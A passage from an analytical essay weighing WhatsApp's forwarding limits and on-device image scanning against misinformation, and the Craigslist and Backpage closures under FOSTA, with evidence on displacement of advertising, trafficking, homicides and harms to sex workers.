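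Official health advice had a good substitute for forwarding. WhatsApp worked with the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries, which sent hundreds of millions of messages directly to people who asked for information. A neighbour warning that the local clinic had run out of oxygen had no such channel, but could still forward the warning to one chat after another. The limit only slows a message, whereas the Philippine block on links stopped texts containing them from arriving at all.

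The limits don't apply to original messages, so people organising an event can avoid most of the inconvenience by writing to their own contacts. They can also use a broadcast list, which sends one message to up to 256 contacts. The limits affect them more if they depend on strangers to pass the message on.

People spreading rumours can use these options too. Gadgets 360 pointed out in 2020 that users could still copy the text of a heavily forwarded message and paste it into as many chats as they liked. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil and concluded that users can easily get round the limits. When WhatsApp had labelled some copies of a picture or video as heavily forwarded, 59% of the duplicates lacked the label.

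Not all of those missing labels are signs of evasion, because the counter measures the length of a chain. A picture that many people forward only once or twice can spread widely without getting the label. These studies also follow messages only within WhatsApp, so they would miss a rumour that moved to another app, as text scams did in the Philippines.

The limit probably discourages casual forwarding most. Reis and colleagues say that people who forward false health information mostly hope it will help someone, and that well-meant forwarding of kidnapping rumours has led to killings. A parent who believes kidnappers are in the next village will spend an extra two minutes warning everyone. So forwarding may fall by less than 70% for the most dangerous rumours and by more than that for greetings.

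### Scanning messages on the phone

Melo and colleagues suggested a quarantine that would temporarily stop suspicious content from spreading. To do this to a particular rumour, WhatsApp would need some way to recognise it. Reis and colleagues propose letting the phone do that, since it holds the message in readable form before encrypting it:

1. WhatsApp keeps a list of digital fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be false, and sends it to every phone.
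2. When a user tries to send an image, the app compares its fingerprint with the list.
3. If they match, the app warns the user or refuses to send the image. Otherwise, it encrypts and sends the image as usual.
4. The recipient's phone checks again after decrypting the image, and can add a warning or prevent further forwarding.

They tested the potential of this approach on false images from public political groups. In Brazil, 40.7% of the shares came after a fact-checker had debunked the image. In India the figure was 82.2%, or 71.7% excluding one image shared over 1,000 times. Slowing a rumour evidently doesn't help to correct it if the fact-check never reaches the people sharing it. But these percentages cover only fact-checked images. The method would miss a new fake, including one made with AI, until a fact-checker had examined it.

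The main objection to scanning messages on the device is privacy. Abelson, Anderson and Bellovin (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, argue that such scanning creates serious risks for everyone and can fail, be evaded or be abused. Encryption offers little protection if software inspects the message before it is encrypted. *When PETs misbehave* (2023) warns of "function creep", the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose. A list that begins with kidnapping rumours might later include cartoons of a president. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) points out that the scanner could also contain flaws that attackers exploit.

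Reis and colleagues reply that the phone does all the matching, so WhatsApp never sees the message and the encryption stays intact. This is a good answer if the phone only shows its user a warning, but their proposal would also let Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, count matches and collect statistics on users who repeatedly send listed images. The company would then learn something about what those people sent privately.

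A system that warns users without reporting anything is much easier to defend, but users would still have to trust whoever controls the list and every future update. The forwarding limit is worse at detecting falsehoods, but it can't identify a government's critics by what they say.

Recipients could also send suspicious messages to a fact-checker themselves. *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024) proposes a chatbot for this, which avoids the privacy problem because users choose what to disclose. WhatsApp tried a similar tip line in India, but Poynter (2019) reported that the start-up running it soon said it could not verify every rumour. Such services also depend on recipients doubting the messages, and Garimella and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which anyone in a group had challenged a false claim.

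## Craigslist, Backpage and the closure of sex-work advertising

WhatsApp's forwarding limits meant a few extra taps for most users. When American websites stopped carrying advertisements for sex, the change harmed a much smaller group, many of them poor, who used the sites to find clients and check them before meeting. The aim was to stop sex trafficking, which American law defines as commercial sex "induced by force, fraud, or coercion", or any commercial sex involving someone under 18.

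Prostitution is illegal in nearly all of the United States, so people disagree about whether adults who choose to sell sex count as legitimate users. But if closing the sites was a measure against trafficking, its effect on welfare includes whatever those adults lost.

### Two closures at Craigslist

Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, began opening "erotic services" sections in American cities in 2002. In 2009, under pressure from state officials, it replaced them with an "adult" section where staff reviewed advertisements before publication. The attorneys general of 17 states still thought the company was doing too little about prostitution and child trafficking, and Craigslist closed the section in September 2010. PBS's *Craigslist drops adult services ads* reported that some of the attorneys general already feared the advertisements would move to less closely watched parts of Craigslist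 or to other sites.

*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) notes that nearly all of Craigslist's advertisements for commercial sex ended up in its personals section, which was meant for people looking for partners. Many more went to a rival, Backpage, which was taking in $135 million a year by 2015.

On March 21, 2018, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). Craigslist closed its American personals two days later. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, five days before FOSTA became law, so they evidently didn't need the new law to do it. C-Fam, an advocacy group that welcomed the closures, listed several more from the same few days, including part of VerifyHim, a service that sex workers used to check on clients.

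### Why closing a section was safer than screening it

Until 2018, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protected websites from liability for what their users posted. FOSTA removed that protection from sites that "knowingly assist, facilitate, or support sex trafficking". The law also made it a crime to run a site with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Operators face up to 25 years in prison if they promote or facilitate the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregard that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking.

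Supporters hoped that liability would make sites monitor their advertisements better. But if a company ran a million advertisements a month, 1,000 of which involved trafficking, screeners who caught 99% of those would still miss ten a month, and any of the ten could lead to a lawsuit. Screening also makes it harder for the company to argue that it didn't know what was in the advertisements, because its staff have read them. Closing the section ends nearly all of the risk, and the company loses only that section's revenue, while users bear the rest of the loss.

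Craigslist gave a similar explanation, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. A company that screened carefully might well have been safe from prosecution, since the crime requires intent, but few companies would want to test that in court over a minor part of their business. The EU's ban on nudification tools exempts general-purpose systems with adequate safeguards, but FOSTA has no comparable exemption for a site that screens diligently and misses something. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* treats FOSTA as a cautionary tale for further changes to platforms' liability.

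### The case for closing Backpage

Supporters of closure had good reason to distrust screening by Backpage. In a lawsuit against the site, three women said that traffickers had advertised them there from the age of 15, and one estimated that she had been raped more than 1,000 times as a result. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that Section 230, as it then stood, barred their claims, so Backpage owed them no damages even if it had profited from their abuse.

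A Senate investigation concluded in 2017 that Backpage had knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficking victims. When customers submitted advertisements containing terms such as "lolita", "little girl" and "amber alert" (an American alert for an abducted child), Backpage's software deleted the terms and the site published the rest. Backpage had a working detector, at least for the most blatant cases, and used it to hide the evidence. A more accurate detector would not have helped victims as long as the people running it wanted the revenue.

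Even an honest operator would have struggled to detect the less blatant cases. Justice Department officials say that advertisements rarely, if ever, indicate trafficking. *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?* (Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat, 2019) cites research in Arizona on online posts that gave ages from 18 to 26 for girls who were really between 14 and 18.

The scale of trafficking on these sites is much less certain, and nobody has a reliable base rate. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children said that public reports of suspected child sex trafficking rose by 846% between 2010 and 2014, and that three-quarters came from advertisements on Backpage. The site evidently carried many suspicious advertisements, but a public website also makes suspected abuse easier to see and report. Feifer and colleagues also cite a study of Nevada's online market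 in which only 28% of sellers appeared to be adults working independently with no risk of trafficking. The other 72% had some sign of risk, but that does not establish that they were victims.

Some supporters of the closures would reject the comparison between victims and willing sellers. Feifer and colleagues describe the sex trade as inherently violent and use the term "prostituted women". On that view, women lose little of value when an advertising site closes, and a smaller market is a benefit in itself, but the closures would still have to shrink the market to achieve that benefit.

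### Where the advertisements went

Zeng and colleagues tested this with counts from 14 advertising sites in 153 cities. All the cities lost Craigslist's personals and Backpage at about the same time, but some had relied on them far more than others. If the closures caused a change, it should be largest in the cities that had used the two sites most.

Advertising on other sites grew most in those cities. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from Craigslist or Backpage had led to 0.73 new ones elsewhere, and the number was still rising. More than three-quarters of the increase went to sites based outside the United States. The evidence of displacement is better here than for MrDeepfakes, where no such comparison between places was possible.

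The true figure for displacement could be higher or lower than 0.73. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an increase in spam and scams on the remaining advertising sites, and fake advertisements are counted as replacements. But sellers also moved to social media, "sugar dating" sites, which pair people for paid relationships, and "hobby boards", where buyers review sellers, and much of that activity would not appear in a count of advertisements.

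Zeng and colleagues found no clear effect on trafficking, arrests or violence in the nine months after the closures. The estimates below compare what happened with what their model predicts would have happened without the closures. The ranges come from converting the paper's standard errors into percentages.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
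| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

The paper calls these results precisely estimated, but the ranges for trafficking and homicide are wide. Trafficking could have fallen by as much as a quarter or risen by as much as two-fifths. The results count against any claim that the closures transformed the trade, for better or worse, but they don't rule out effects that would matter a great deal to the people involved.

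*The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022) argues that closing more sites would greatly disrupt the main way traffickers reach buyers. That may be right, since we can't tell much from two closures about what would happen if most sites closed. Zeng and colleagues point to online piracy, where shutting one large site mostly sent users to other sites, but acting against enough sites at once led some people to buy legally. They suggest that internet providers block many sites at once, including foreign ones, but say there is no evidence yet on whether this would reduce trafficking.

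### What investigators lost

Backpage had been useful to the police. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau's ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had "significantly decreased" since the seizure. FBI officials explained that investigators knew the site well and it generally responded to legal requests. This is compatible with the Senate's findings, since a company can answer a subpoena about one advertisement and still disguise thousands of others.

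Foreign sites may ignore such requests. Investigators then have to ask another government for help, which can take months or years. Payments in cryptocurrency and gift cards are harder to trace, and some messaging apps encrypt conversations or delete them automatically.

The loss of evidence also affects the trafficking figure in the table, which counts recorded cases. If police were finding a smaller share of victims, the count could stay flat even as trafficking increased.

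Closure could still have been the right choice even if it made detection worse. Suppose that 73% of trafficking advertisements moved elsewhere and that traffickers stopped selling the other victims altogether, which is a generous assumption. If police now find one in ten of the victims still advertised, about 66 of every 100 original victims are still being sold and haven't been found. Closure then made things worse only if police had been finding more than 34 in 100 before it. If 95% of the advertisements moved, that threshold drops to about 15 in 100. The actual rates are unknown, but the example shows why the FBI's complaint has more force the more completely the market recovers.

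Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) reports that FOSTA's supporters promised law enforcement new tools against such websites, but prosecutors barely used those tools. By March 2021, the Justice Department had brought one case under the provision for aggravated offences, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide. No court had ordered compensation for victims under that provision, and the one civil suit GAO found had failed. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new, could not apply to earlier conduct, and added little to the racketeering and money-laundering charges that already worked.

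Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to call the law useless after three years. The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of a law that led companies to close sections before anyone charged them. FOSTA clearly changed what companies did, but the evidence that this helped victims is much weaker.

### Did Craigslist prevent murders?

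Opponents said the closures would lead to deaths, because women who could not advertise online would go back to working on the street. Much of their evidence came from the opening of Craigslist's erotic services section. *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp, 2024) estimates that the section reduced female homicides by 12–18% and reported rapes by 7–9%.

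Craigslist opened the section at different times in different cities, without announcing it. The method compares the change in a city's murder rate after the section opened with the change over the same period in cities that did not yet have it. This controls for lasting differences between cities and for nationwide trends. The main remaining risk is that something else reduced murders in each city at about the time the section opened.

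An early version, *Craigslist’s Effect on Violence Against Women* (2017), estimated that the section reduced female homicides by 17.4%, starting about ten months after it opened. Murders in the two groups of cities had followed similar paths beforehand. The section had no clear effect on killings of men or on manslaughter, and the arrival of Craigslist without it had no effect on murders of women. The paper also lists results of 1.3% and 1.1% from two alternative calculations, but these look like absolute changes in the murder rate. If so, they equal reductions of roughly 10% and 8% from the average of about 0.13 female homicides a month per 100,000 people.

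Feifer and colleagues object that murders of women were falling anyway, partly because fewer men were killing their partners. The comparison between cities controls for most of this decline, unless partner killings happened to fall faster wherever the section had just opened. Their objection to the size of the effect is much harder to answer. Killings of prostitutes by clients make up 2.7% of female homicides, according to the best available estimate, which comes from limited data. That is fewer than 100 deaths a year nationwide, yet the 2017 paper implies that Craigslist saved about 269 women a year in its sample of cities alone.

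Cunningham and colleagues reply that official records miss many of these deaths. The records certainly miss some, because police may not find a body for months or know that the victim was a sex worker. But a 12% fall could come entirely from sex workers only if they had made up at least 12% of murdered women beforehand, more than four times their estimated share. The section may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the headline figure suggests.

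The explanation is also uncertain. Sex workers say advertising online lets them screen clients, but the 2017 paper found no increase in mentions of screening in 344,561 reviews that clients had posted on another site. Reviews come only from men the women agreed to meet, so they would not show how many dangerous men the women turned away. Moving indoors is another possible explanation, though indoor work is also dangerous. In a Chicago study that Feifer and colleagues cite, half of the women in escort services reported forced sex.

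*Negotiated Safety?* (Tjaden and Makin, 2024) found that greater interest in Backpage was associated with lower female homicide rates across 120 American areas between 2004 and 2018. This points the same way, but the correlation can't show that Backpage caused the lower rates.

The flat homicide figures after 2018 are consistent with the Craigslist study. Fully reversing a 12–18% reduction would raise homicides by about 14–22%, which is within the range in the table. Most advertising had also moved to other websites, so most of any protection it gave would have remained. That move undermines both the claim that closure stopped trafficking and the claim that it sent sex workers in general back to the street.

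### Who paid for the closures

Sex workers who move their advertisements to another site can still be worse off if the new site charges more or brings fewer clients. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) reports a survey in which Hacking//Hustling, a collective of sex workers, asked people to compare their lives before and after April 2018. Of the 98 people who answered online, 72.5% reported greater economic instability and about 81% had difficulty advertising. Nearly half said they could no longer afford to advertise. Sex work was the only source of income for 47% of respondents.

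These figures show that some people suffered serious losses, but not how common such losses were. The collective recruited through sex workers' online communities and openly opposes FOSTA, so people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. About a quarter of respondents lived outside the United States. The survey could also have missed the worst cases, since people who had lost internet access couldn't fill it in. Blunt and Wolf conclude that the closures increased exposure to violence and did nothing against trafficking, but this kind of survey can't establish either claim.

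The collective also surveyed 38 mostly street-based workers through a support organisation in Massachusetts. These workers did not feel the same immediate effects, and 78% had no bank account, so many had probably never depended on online advertising. The losses fell mainly on people who had used the internet to avoid working on the street or for a manager.

Later research has produced broadly similar findings. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, describes a survey by Melissa Ditmore and colleagues of 440 American sex workers as further evidence that losing online platforms made their lives worse. *The consequences of FOSTA-SESTA in Aotearoa New Zealand*, based on 20 interviews in Auckland, describes workers returning to the streets or to brothels after Backpage closed, while one remaining site became dominant. Sex work is legal in New Zealand, so these workers lost a lawful way of finding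 clients because of a decision in another country.

Measuring such losses by how much money people would accept to give up a service is likely to understate them. A woman who can't pay this week's rent might accept $50 to give up an advertisement that lets her avoid working on the street, while a well-off person might demand $500 to give up a music app. The low figure reflects how badly she needs the money as well as what the advertisement is worth to her.

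Restricted access also fits this case badly. A site could require proof of age and identity from everyone who advertises, which would make it harder to sell children there. But where prostitution is illegal, those records would identify adults who were breaking the law, and the police could seize the records along with the site.
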